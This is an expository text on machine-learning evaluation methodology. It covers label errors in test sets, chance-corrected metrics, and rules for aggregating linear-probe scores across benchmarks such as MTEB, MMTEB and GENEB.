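If 10% of a test set's labels are wrong, a probe that always predicts the true class scores 90%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets, but the rate varies widely. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, estimates it at 0.8% for CIFAR-10 and 11.1% for ImageNet's validation set. An accuracy of 90% is therefore about nine points below what a perfect classifier should get on CIFAR-10, but about one point above what it should get on ImageNet.

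The ImageNet figure comes from new labels in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Of the 50,000 validation images, 1,886 show nothing from the 1,000 classes. Another 4,150 show something from those classes, but not from the class in the original label. Together they make up 12% of the set.

Yet models can exceed this kind of ceiling by reproducing the label errors. Among images that have a valid class, a perfect classifier could match the original label on at most 91.4%. EVA-02, a large image model, matched it on 91.3%. When the original label was right, EVA-02 named a correct class about 97% of the time, which accounts for at most 88.5 points of its score. At least 2.8 points must therefore come from images where it gave the same wrong answer as the original label. These number at least 1,370, a third of all the wrong labels in this group. A likely explanation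 is that ImageNet's training labels contain similar mistakes, which a model can learn. A linear probe fitted to those labels could learn them too.

Label errors can also affect some models more than others. DINOv3 led SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images with captions, by 0.7 points on the original labels and trailed it by 0.7 points on the new ones. Some of this shift may instead come from the new scoring, which accepts any valid label for the third of the images that have several. *Pervasive Label Errors* found that correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change how models ranked on the full benchmarks.

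The effect of random errors depends on the number of classes. If someone replaces a fraction $\rho$ of the labels with classes drawn at random, Renggli and colleagues' formula for the lowest possible error becomes

$$R^*_\rho = R^* + \rho\left(1 - \frac{1}{K} - R^*\right)$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest possible error with the original labels. Suppose $R^*$ is 0 and $\rho$ is 20%. The best possible accuracy is then 90% with two classes, 82% with ten and 80.2% with a hundred, because a random draw is more likely to hit the right class when there are few of them. Real annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so their errors don't follow this formula exactly.

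### Four probes with 90% accuracy

Suppose four probes each have an accuracy of 90%. The first distinguishes two equally common classes, and the second distinguishes a hundred classes, with its errors spread evenly. The third and fourth classify data where 90% of the inputs belong to one class. The third always predicts that class, while the fourth is right for 90% of the inputs in each class.

| Measure | 2 equal classes | 100 equal classes | 90/10 split, always the common class | 90/10 split, 90% right in each class |
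|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.80 | 0.90 | undefined | 0.62 |
| Usable information | 0.53 bits | 5.51 bits | 0 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Share of label entropy | 53% | 83% | 0% | 45% |

The table's values for usable information are for probes that report how often each class occurs among the inputs that receive the same guess. For the first two probes, these values equal the lower bounds from Fano's inequality. A probe whose confidence varies between inputs can extract more. For example, a two-class probe that is certain and right on half the inputs and 80% sure on the other half still has 90% accuracy but extracts 0.64 bits.

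### What each correction leaves out

*Balanced accuracy* is the share of each class's inputs that the probe gets right, averaged over classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that this average doesn't depend on how common each class is, and that any random guesser scores $1/K$ in expectation, where $K$ is the number of classes. The probe that always names the common class therefore scores only $1/K$, but the other three all score 0.90. Macro-F1 does depend on how common each class is. Opitz also warns that papers use that name for two formulas, whose results can differ by up to 0.5.

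Balanced accuracy is independent of class frequencies only for a fixed classifier, and a benchmark fits a new probe to each dataset. Suppose a feature's values form a bell curve for each of two classes, the curves are equally wide, and a boundary halfway between them classifies 90% of each class correctly. If one class becomes nine times as common as the other, the most accurate boundary moves towards the rare class. Accuracy rises to 95%, but balanced accuracy falls to 82%, even though the feature separates the classes as well as before.

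*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the accuracy expected by chance. If $a$ is the accuracy and $a_e$ is the accuracy of random guesses that name each class as often as the probe does, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_e}{1 - a_e}$$

With two equal classes, $a_e$ is 0.50, so an accuracy of 0.90 gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. With a hundred equal classes, $a_e$ is 0.01 and the same accuracy gives a kappa of 0.90. For the probe that always predicts the common class, $a_e$ is 0.90 and kappa is 0. For two classes, the *Matthews correlation* is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels. It usually behaves like kappa, but it is undefined if the probe always makes the same prediction, in which case software often reports 0.

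Kappa depends on class frequencies, even when the probe's accuracy on each class stays the same. In the first and last columns of the table, both probes get 90% of each class right, but kappa is 0.80 for one and 0.59 for the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) found the same pattern over thousands of combinations of error rates and class frequencies, with lower kappa and Matthews correlation if one class was very rare or very common. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) is therefore too optimistic in arguing that kappa makes different classification problems comparable because subtracting the expected accuracy removes the effects of class number and imbalance. Kappa also has a lower maximum if the probe predicts classes at the wrong rates, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out. If a class makes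 up 10% of the data and the probe assigns 30% of inputs to it, kappa can't exceed 0.41.

Another correction subtracts the score of the same kind of probe on raw inputs. Suppose a raw-pixel probe scores 85% on the two equal classes and 20% on the hundred. The encoder's gains are then 5 and 70 points, so the first task was mostly easy without the encoder. On the two skewed datasets, a raw-pixel probe that had learned nothing could also score 90%. The gain in accuracy would then be zero even for the last probe, which correctly classifies nine in ten of the rare cases. Balanced accuracy or bits are therefore better units for the gain. A small gain is still ambiguous, because the pixels may have been enough, the encoder may have failed, or the labels may be too noisy for any classifier to do better.

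Usable information accounts for class frequencies and the probe's confidence, but raw bits favour datasets with many classes. An encoder can provide at most 1 bit about two classes and 6.64 bits about a hundred. Dividing by the label entropy puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. The hundred-class probe still scores higher, at 83% compared with 53%, because narrowing a hundred classes down to one that is right 90% of the time removes a larger share of the uncertainty.

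None of these measures corrects for similar classes, small training sets or label errors. For example, if someone replaces 20% of the labels in a two-class dataset with random ones, one label in ten will be wrong. A probe that always predicts the true class then has an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.80, and recovers 53% of the label entropy. The first probe in the table has the same scores, so they could come from a perfect representation or a mediocre one.

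### Difficulty as a lack of usable information

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed measuring a dataset's difficulty by how little usable information a given family of models can extract from it. This reverses the usual comparison by keeping the model fixed and varying the dataset. They trained BERT-base on three datasets. The task in SNLI and MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in CoLA it is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical.

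BERT extracted the most information from SNLI, less from MultiNLI and least from CoLA. On SNLI, the class averages ranged from 1.06 to 1.31 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three equally common classes. SNLI and MultiNLI can be compared fairly because they have the same task and the same three classes, but MultiNLI draws on a wider range of genres. CoLA has only two classes, so it can't provide more than 1 bit however easy it is. Comparing CoLA with the other two by the share of label entropy extracted would be more informative.

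They also measured difficulty for single examples. If the model gives the correct label $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x)$ with the input and $p(y)$ without it, the *pointwise* information is

$$\log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y)$$

A negative value means that the input made the model less confident in the correct label. On all three datasets, the model began to make errors when the value fell to about 0.5 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw this as a reason to compare datasets in bits, since accuracy has no such common threshold.

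But much of the agreement follows from the number of classes. A model that picks the most probable class can't be wrong if it gives the correct one a probability above one half. So errors are impossible when an example has more than $-\log_2 p(y) - 1$ bits of pointwise information, which is 0.58 for three equally common classes. SNLI and MultiNLI both have three classes, so we should expect a threshold near 0.5. With ten equally common classes, errors can occur up to 2.32 bits, and with a hundred, up to 5.64. On CIFAR-10, a probe that gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and another class 0.45 is wrong, even though the example has 2 bits of pointwise information.

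The models in these experiments were fine-tuned, so the family included BERT with any setting of its weights. A low value then means that the dataset is hard for that architecture with the available training data. If the features are frozen and the family is linear, a low value may only mean that the encoder didn't make the classes linearly decodable. By this measure, the XOR pattern is as hard as possible for a linear family but as easy as possible for a small network.

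Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that testing a large model family makes it unnecessary to test a smaller one inside it, since the dataset is at least as easy for the larger one. This is reasonable for judging a dataset but not an encoder, whose features matter because the linear family is limited. The difference between the two families' results can still be useful as an estimate of how much information fine-tuning could make available beyond what a linear probe already finds.

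Results also vary between large models. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.969 bits in SNLI with the language model T5-base, compared with an average of about 1.19 bits for BERT. Part of the gap may come from the paper's method, which has T5 write out the label as text.

A dataset can also be easy because superficial cues predict its labels. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, BERT extracted 0.724 bits of usable information about the label from the full text and 0.490 bits from just 50 potentially offensive words. A high score could therefore mostly reflect detecting swear words and slurs. Removing such shortcuts may affect measures of difficulty differently. In *Measuring Adversarial Datasets*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse their sentiment. The new reviews were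 slightly easier than the originals as measured by usable information, but they also contained fewer shortcuts, which would make them harder.

### A hard dataset or a poor representation?

If a linear probe on one encoder does badly on a dataset, the score can't reveal whether the dataset or the encoder is responsible. Let $R^*_X$ be the lowest possible error from the raw inputs and $R^*_Z$ the lowest possible error from the features. The probe's error $R$ is then a sum of three parts:

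$$R = R^*_X + (R^*_Z - R^*_X) + (R - R^*_Z)$$

A probe's error has three parts. The first comes from ambiguous inputs and wrong labels, the second from information that the encoder lost, and the third from information that the probe couldn't use. An error of 20% might split into 18, 1 and 1 points, or into 1, 4 and 15, and testing a single encoder gives only the total. The third part may itself come from badly arranged features or from too few training examples.

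A second encoder can settle the question if it does well. If the same kind of probe reaches 5% error on its features, an error that low is possible on the dataset, and the first encoder's features account for the other 15 points of its 20% error. If both encoders have 20% error, the dataset may be hard or they may share a weakness. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (2022) found that several datasets kept almost the same order of difficulty with a ResNet-10 and a ResNet-18, but these encoders are so similar that they probably share most weaknesses. In tests by Marks, Griffin and Corso, difficulty scores from CLIP and DINOv2 agreed well with each other and predicted the best published error rates on 19 datasets, with a correlation of 0.64 for the largest CLIP model. Scores from older ResNet encoders predicted those error rates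 only weakly, so the choice of encoder can also distort a measure of difficulty.

An input isn't necessarily hard just because many models get it wrong. Guo looked at the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels got wrong. Among the 1,833 with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object. A benchmark made from inputs that models fail on may therefore collect labelling mistakes.

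Human judgments don't depend on any encoder, so they are useful for estimating the first part of the error. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest possible error for two classes from probabilities like these vote shares, without using the inputs. If 45 of 50 people choose one class, the best guess for that input is wrong 10% of the time, and averaging the minority share over all inputs gives the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that examples on which people agreed more had more usable information for BERT.

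But agreement between people is only a rough guide to the highest accuracy possible. Non-experts may all confuse two species of snake that a specialist or a good encoder can tell apart. Careful annotators also differ. Two complete relabellings of ImageNet's validation set put the share of wrong original labels at 11.1% and 15.7%. They agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so the limit on accuracy is uncertain by several percentage points. If the labels come from a biopsy or a later diagnosis, human performance on the same images may be a poor standard.

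A third option is to estimate the lowest possible error from the best features available. Renggli and colleagues' method, described earlier, keeps the lowest estimate from many encoders because the estimate from a single encoder can be misleading. On IMDb film reviews, the gap between the estimate and the best known error was twice as large with one text encoder as with another. On SST-2, another set of film reviews, the second encoder's gap was 1.5 times as large as the first's. Taking the minimum avoids such mistakes only if at least one encoder suits the task and there is enough data for the estimate to converge.

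*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) estimates the difficulty of a dataset without using an encoder. It fits a model of how the images in each class are distributed, then calculates the lowest possible error under that model. Ranking datasets by this error gave mostly the same order as ranking them by the best published error, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model fits the real images. On two versions of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the best published error was much higher than the estimate. Classifiers may still have had room to improve, or the fitted model may have made the characters look easier to tell apart than they are.

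## How should scores from many datasets be combined to rank representations?

Suppose linear probes on two encoders reach these accuracies on three datasets.

| Encoder | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean accuracy | Datasets won | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 70% | 73.3% | 2 | 1.15 |
| B | 95% | 55% | 69% | 73.0% | 1 | 1.32 |

The *log-odds* of an accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%. A has the higher mean accuracy and more wins, but B has the higher mean log-odds.

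Averaging the accuracies ranks A first, because the five-point leads of B on dataset 1 and A on dataset 2 cancel out, leaving A's one-point lead on dataset 3. Averaging the log-odds ranks B first, because an increase from 90% to 95% raises the log-odds by 0.75 and an increase from 55% to 60% raises them by only 0.20, so B's lead on dataset 1 outweighs A's leads on the other two combined.

### What the large suites do

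An influential early suite came with CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures from the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the features of 66 models on 27 datasets, choosing the penalty on validation data each time. They ranked the models by the plain average of the 27 scores. Most were accuracies, but one was an AUROC and another a mean average precision, so a point on any of these metrics counted equally.

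The text benchmark MTEB mixes even more kinds of score. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) describes the original version as having 58 datasets in eight categories, only some of which use a probe. For classification, MTEB fits logistic regression and reports accuracy. For clustering, it runs k-means and measures how well the clusters match the classes. Several other categories use the cosine similarity between embeddings, without fitting anything. MTEB's overall score is therefore only partly a measure of class information, and readers who want that measure can use the classification column.

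The newer English version has 41 datasets in seven categories. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) lists its two averages, one over all tasks and one over the category averages. The choice of average affects how much the probes count. In the multilingual version, 43 of 132 tasks are ordinary classification, so they make up about a third of the first average but only an eighth of the second.

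That multilingual version comes from *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which expanded the benchmark to more than 500 tasks. The paper reports both averages but ranks models by *Borda count*, a voting rule from elections. Each task serves as a voter, ranking all the models, and a model gets points according to how many others it beats. In the middle of the paper's table of 12 models, the order depends on which rule is used.

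| Model | Borda points | Mean over tasks | Mean over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-base | 944 | 57.0 | 56.5 |
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 830 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| multilingual-e5-small | 784 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| LaBSE | 719 | 52.1 | 51.9 |

Multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth by Borda count and eighth by either mean. It has the highest average of the 12 models at judging whether two texts are related (81.2), but it scores only 52.1 at matching sentences with their translations, where the leading model scores 80.1. A gap that large lowers a mean considerably, but Borda count uses only a model's rank on each task, which limits the effect of a low score.

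According to the *Tasks* page of MTEB's documentation, each task has one main score, and the software leaves out datasets that a newer version has replaced unless the user asks for them. The *Available Benchmarks* page lists suites by version, since even one added task can change the ranking. For example, version 1.1 of the chemistry suite differs from the first version by a single retrieval task.

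Other groups have built on this framework or adopted similar rules. MTEB-BR compares 93 models on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese. Hakari-Bench tests document retrieval, so it uses no probes. It sorts models by Borda score but also shows two kinds of mean.

### What averages, log-odds and ranks assume

A plain average counts a point equally on every dataset, so the datasets on which encoders differ most have the most influence on the ranking. If scores range over 30 points on one dataset and 2 points on another, the first almost entirely determines the order, even though both have the same weight in the average. Dividing each dataset's scores by their standard deviation equalises the datasets' influence, but on a saturated dataset it mostly magnifies noise.

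Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) used log-odds in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, which compared 16 networks on 12 datasets. They also adjusted for each dataset's difficulty by subtracting its mean over all networks. If $p_{ed}$ is the accuracy of encoder $e$ on dataset $d$, with $E$ encoders and $D$ datasets, the adjusted score is

$$q_e = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left[\ln\frac{p_{ed}}{1-p_{ed}} - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}\ln\frac{p_{jd}}{1-p_{jd}}\right]$$

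This gives −0.08 for A and +0.08 for B. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers every encoder's score on a given dataset by the same amount. But it removes differences in dataset difficulty from the error bars, which would otherwise be much wider than the differences between encoders.

Log-odds counts equal proportional changes in the odds of a correct answer as equal improvements. This is reasonable if the last few errors are the hardest to remove, but chance affects the score more when there are few errors. With 1,000 test inputs, the difference between five errors and three is 0.51 in log-odds, two and a half times the difference between 55% and 60% accuracy. The standard error of a log-odds score is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ for $n$ test inputs and accuracy $p$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.45 at 99.5% accuracy and 0.06 at 60%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds,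 so it must be corrected before averaging. If wrong labels limit measured accuracy to 91%, the log-odds score of an encoder close to that limit doesn't show that it is nearly perfect.

Ranks avoid the need to decide how much a point on each dataset should count. If there are no ties, average rank and Borda count always produce the same order, since Borda count gives $m - r$ points to an encoder ranked $r$th among $m$. Both methods treat a 0.1-point lead in score the same as a 20-point lead. The comparison between two encoders also depends on which others are in the table. Here are A and B again, with two weaker encoders added.

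| Encoder | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 70% | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 |
| B | 95% | 55% | 69% | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| C | 92% | 50% | 62% | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| D | 93% | 52% | 60% | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |

A leads B by two points to one without C and D, but B leads by seven to six when they are included, because both rank between A and B on dataset 1. A new submission to a public leaderboard can therefore reverse the order of two existing models. Ranks are still attractive for a suite like MTEB, where an average would have to combine accuracies, correlations and retrieval scores.

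### Estimating quality and difficulty together

All these rules become unreliable when some scores are missing. Suppose encoder A scores 90%, 70% and 50% on an easy, a medium and a hard dataset, while B scores 88% and 68% on the first two and has no result on the third. B's mean is 78% and A's is 70%, although A did better on both datasets they share.

A *two-way additive model* corrects this by giving each encoder a quality $q_e$ and each dataset an easiness $t_d$:

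$$s_{ed} = q_e + t_d + \varepsilon_{ed}$$

Here $s_{ed}$ is the score, in accuracy or log-odds, and $\varepsilon_{ed}$ is the part of it that the other two terms don't explain. Fitting the model by least squares puts A two points ahead of B. If no scores are missing, the fitted qualities give the same order as the plain average, so the model helps only with incomplete tables.

The model assumes that an encoder's advantage is the same on every dataset, apart from noise. It would predict 48% for B on the hard dataset, which is wrong if B is unusually good or bad at that kind of task. The prediction is also likely to be too high if B's developers left the dataset out because they knew the result would be poor.

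*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, applies a similar idea to single test inputs. The probability that encoder $e$, with its probe, classifies input $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-a_i(\theta_e - b_i)\bigr)}$$

where $\theta_e$ is the encoder's quality, $b_i$ the input's difficulty and $a_i$ its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates good encoders from poor ones. Take an input of difficulty 0 and two encoders of quality 0 and 1. If the discrimination is 2, their chances of success are 50% and 88%. If it is 0.5, they are 50% and 62%, so the result reveals much less about which encoder is better. Some mislabelled inputs get a negative discrimination, because better encoders more often miss the wrong label. That makes the model useful for finding them.

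If all inputs discriminate equally and every encoder has classified all of them, item response theory ranks encoders by total correct answers. A dataset with 50,000 test inputs then counts fifty times as much as one with 1,000, which is rarely desirable. The standard model also assumes that results on different inputs are independent given encoder quality and input difficulty. But in a probe benchmark, all inputs of a dataset share one fitted probe, so a badly chosen penalty can lower an encoder's results on all of them.

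Both models summarise an encoder in a single number. Whether that is reasonable depends on how similarly encoders rank on different kinds of task.

### GENEB: forty encoders on a hundred tasks

*GENEB* (ICML 2026) provides unusually complete evidence on this. Earlier papers on DNA encoders used different tasks and procedures, so their results were hard to compare. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov tested each of 40 encoders, with 2 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 classification tasks in 13 categories. They averaged each encoder's vectors over the DNA sequence, fitted logistic regression to the averaged vectors and measured the Matthews correlation, averaged over five random seeds. For the overall score, they averaged within each category and then across categories.

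GENERator-Eukaryote-3B, trained on genes from organisms whose cells have a nucleus, came first with a score of 0.605 but led in only four of the 13 categories.

| Category | Tasks | Leading encoder | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding or non-coding DNA | 1 | GENERator-Eukaryote-3B | 0.904 |
| Promoters (where the reading of a gene starts) | 22 | GENERator-Eukaryote-3B | 0.774 |
| Species | 3 | GenomeOcean-4B | 0.762 |
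| Chromatin accessibility | 1 | GENERator-Eukaryote-3B | 0.728 |
| Transcription factor binding | 5 | Enformer | 0.698 |
| Viruses and phages | 2 | GenomeOcean-4B | 0.697 |
| Mouse enhancers | 5 | Omni-DNA-1B | 0.675 |
| Splice sites | 7 | NT-2.5B-MS | 0.652 |
| Regulatory regions | 2 | Enformer | 0.604 |
| Histone marks (on the proteins DNA wraps around) | 30 | GenomeOcean-4B | 0.545 |
| Enhancers | 8 | Enformer | 0.539 |
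| Long non-coding RNA in plants | 6 | LucaOne | 0.508 |
| DNA methylation | 8 | GENERator-Eukaryote-3B | 0.440 |

Enformer, trained on measurements of gene regulation in humans and mice, had a moderate overall score of 0.549 but was the best choice for three kinds of regulatory task. The encoder that came first most often did so on 20 of the 100 individual tasks, and 15 others shared the remaining 80.

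The overall order hardly depends on how the tasks are weighted. Weighting the 100 tasks equally, instead of the 13 categories, produces a ranking that correlates at 0.988 with the original. The average score changes by only 0.009, and the top five encoders remain the same, although LucaOne and GENERator-Eukaryote-1.2B swap places.

These results are compatible because both averages use the same scores, and the encoders' overall scores range from 0.298 to 0.605. With differences that large, many strengths and weaknesses in single categories cancel out under either weighting. The high correlation shows that the average is stable, but someone who studies splice sites still needs the splice-site scores.

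An average can hide the effect of a design choice in the same way. Across six pairs of encoders with similar designs, training on many species instead of only humans raised the overall score by 0.018. The average change was +0.076 on chromatin accessibility, where all six pairs improved, and −0.025 on viruses and phages.

In the comparison of probes mentioned earlier, on 11 encoders and 13 tasks, Ledneva and colleagues found the same top five with a small neural network as with logistic regression, although LucaOne moved from third to second. The ranking changed more when they refitted the linear probe at five penalty strengths, from very strong to very weak. With all the training data, the average correlation between pairs of these rankings was 0.77 and the lowest was 0.44. LucaOne's average score ranged from 0.415 to 0.614 depending on the penalty, and its best was above GENERator-Eukaryote-3B's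 best of 0.603. The 11 encoders are closer in quality than the full 40, so 0.77 and 0.988 aren't directly comparable. Even so, tuning the penalty for each encoder might well change which one ranks first, which reweighting the tasks did not.

The amount of labelled data also affects the results. The mean score over all 40 encoders fell from 0.488 with the full training sets to 0.253 in the 10-shot setting and 0.106 in the 1-shot setting. "10-shot" normally means ten labelled examples per class, although *GENEB* once describes it as about ten per task. The best encoder changed in 8 of 13 categories between full data and 10-shot. For example, the small encoder MutBERT overtook GENERator-Eukaryote-3B at telling coding from non-coding DNA, 0.748 to 0.694. Some of these changes may be noise because the scores are so low. DNABERT-2, for instance, led on regulatory regions with a score of 0.216.

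Ranking encoders by how little their scores drop when labels are scarce would be a mistake, because an encoder that scores poorly with full data has less room to drop. Evo-1-131K had the smallest drop from full data to 1-shot, but also the lowest overall score with full data.

### Statistical tests over several datasets

An average over datasets also needs a measure of uncertainty. If the aim is to predict which encoder will do better on a new dataset, the sample size is the number of datasets, no matter how many inputs each contains. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends two rank-based tests for this purpose.

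For two encoders, he recommended the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*. It ranks the datasets from the smallest difference between the encoders to the largest, regardless of which encoder won, then adds up the ranks of the datasets each encoder won. In the opening example, the differences are 5, 5 and 1 points. The 1-point difference gets rank 1 and the two 5-point differences tie at rank 2.5, so A has 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 and B has 2.5. A large difference counts for more than a small one, but a single extreme difference can't dominate the result as it can in a t-test.

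Three datasets are too few to give a significant result. If the two encoders were equally good, each of the eight possible patterns of wins would be equally likely, so even winning on all three would give a two-sided p-value of 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six datasets.

For more than two encoders, Demšar recommended the *Friedman test*, which checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, a follow-up called the *Nemenyi test* treats two of $m$ encoders as different if their average ranks over $D$ datasets are at least this far apart:

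$$q\sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6D}}$$

The constant $q$ grows with the number of encoders and is 3.16 for ten encoders at the 5% level. With 27 datasets, the average ranks of two of the ten encoders would have to differ by 2.6 places for the difference to be significant. Detecting a difference half that size would take 108 datasets. Most adjacent encoders on a leaderboard are much closer than this, so their exact order means little.

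These tests assume that the datasets are an independent sample of the tasks people care about, which is seldom true. CLIP's best model beat the best encoder trained on ImageNet on 21 of 27 datasets. If the two models were equally likely to win on each dataset, a result this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of about 0.006. But Radford and colleagues acknowledged that they had assembled their collection somewhat haphazardly and that it had developed alongside CLIP, and a small p-value can't rule out that the choice of datasets favoured CLIP.

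### Choosing the datasets

In the opening example, B has the higher mean if dataset 2 is left out, 82% to 80%, but A leads 65% to 62% if dataset 1 is left out.

The same happens in real suites. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues re-ranked existing models on different subsets of the tasks in well-known benchmarks, including ones for language and vision, and found that the choice of tasks alone could substantially change which models ranked highest. The choice can also change the size of a lead. CLIP's best model led the best earlier encoder by 2.6 points on the 12 datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used, and by 5 points on the larger set of 27.

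Evo-1-131K's last place in *GENEB* is also partly due to the choice of tasks. It is one of the two largest encoders in the comparison, but it was trained only on data from organisms without a cell nucleus, such as bacteria, while 12 of the 13 task categories concern organisms with a nucleus. The result is a good reason not to use Evo's frozen features for human splice sites, but it is little evidence of how they would perform on bacterial genes. Including this one encoder also lowers the rank correlation between size and overall score from 0.69 to 0.57.

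Enevoldsen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shortened MTEB's English suite. They removed datasets that developers often use for training, including MS MARCO and Natural Questions, so that the suite would test models on unfamiliar data. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the old one. Three small English models did worse on the new suite, probably because they had trained on the removed datasets.

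### Near-duplicate tasks

Repeating a dataset increases its weight. If the three-dataset comparison also included a lightly revised copy of dataset 1 with the same scores, B would have the higher mean accuracy, 78.5% to 77.5%, and each representation would win on two datasets.

*GENEB*'s 30 histone tasks contain many such repetitions because they come from three overlapping sources. The tasks cover only 15 distinct marks, of which five appear three times and another five twice. Giving each category equal weight cuts the histone tasks' share of the total from 30% to 7.7%, but the repeated marks still count more than the others within the category. Equal weighting also makes the single task on coding DNA count as much as all 30 histone tasks together, so any peculiarity of that dataset has a large effect.

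Near-duplicates also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the differences between two encoders on any two of $n$ datasets have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then only as precise as an average over this many independent datasets:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 30 datasets and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the effective number of independent datasets is about two. A Wilcoxon test that assumes 30 independent results would therefore give p-values that are far too small.

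Enevoldsen and colleagues use an automatic method to thin out such tasks.

1. Leave out one task, and fit a linear regression that predicts a model's score on it from the model's scores on the other tasks.
2. Use the regression to predict the score of a model that was not part of the fit, and repeat this for every model and task.
3. Remove the task whose predicted scores best match the real ones.
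4. Start again with the remaining tasks, and stop when even the most predictable task has a rank correlation below 0.8 between predicted and real scores.

They also kept any task whose removal would eliminate a language from its category, or whose predictions had too large an absolute error. Together with a manual review, this reduced the multilingual suite from 343 tasks to 132. For the English suite, they used a stricter limit of 0.9 and ended with 41 tasks.

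A weakness of automatic selection is that it keeps tasks that are hard to predict, whether they test an ability that the other tasks miss or their scores are mostly noise. To reduce the risk of including noisy tasks, Enevoldsen and colleagues examine tasks on which two test models score close to chance, nearly perfectly or almost the same before admitting them to the collection.

### What to publish so that others can re-aggregate

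No aggregation rule suits every reader, so the most useful thing a benchmark can publish is the full table of scores, with one row per encoder and one column per dataset. Readers can then compute a different average, drop a dataset or look only at the tasks that resemble their own. The table should leave gaps for missing results and give the reason for each.

For each dataset, readers also need:

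- the metric, the number and frequencies of the classes, and the size of the training and test sets, which are necessary for chance corrections and standard errors;
- the category and the original source, so that they can find near-duplicates;
- which encoders may have trained on it;
- the probe's settings, including the penalty chosen for each encoder, and the variation over seeds and splits.

MTEB already records much of this. Its task descriptions have a field for the datasets a task was adapted from, and its public results include several metrics per task. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes separate version numbers for the datasets, the models and the code, which let readers tell whether two scores come from the same test. Submissions to MTEB-BR should include a results file for each of its 16 main tasks and a command that reproduces them, and a sample is rerun before a submission is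 accepted.

Predictions for individual inputs are even more useful, but papers seldom publish them. With each probe's class probabilities and the true labels, others can compute any metric, run McNemar's test on a pair of encoders, fit an item response model, or rescore everything after someone corrects the labels. Prediction files are small compared with the embeddings. MTEB's software saves predictions only if the user specifies a folder for them.

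Benchmark designers should also list the datasets and encoders they considered but left out. *GENEB* lists 13 encoders that it could not test, mostly because their weights or working code were unavailable, and four kinds of task excluded because they need longer DNA sequences than most of the encoders accept. Readers can then see that the benchmark did not test the main strength of encoders built for long sequences.
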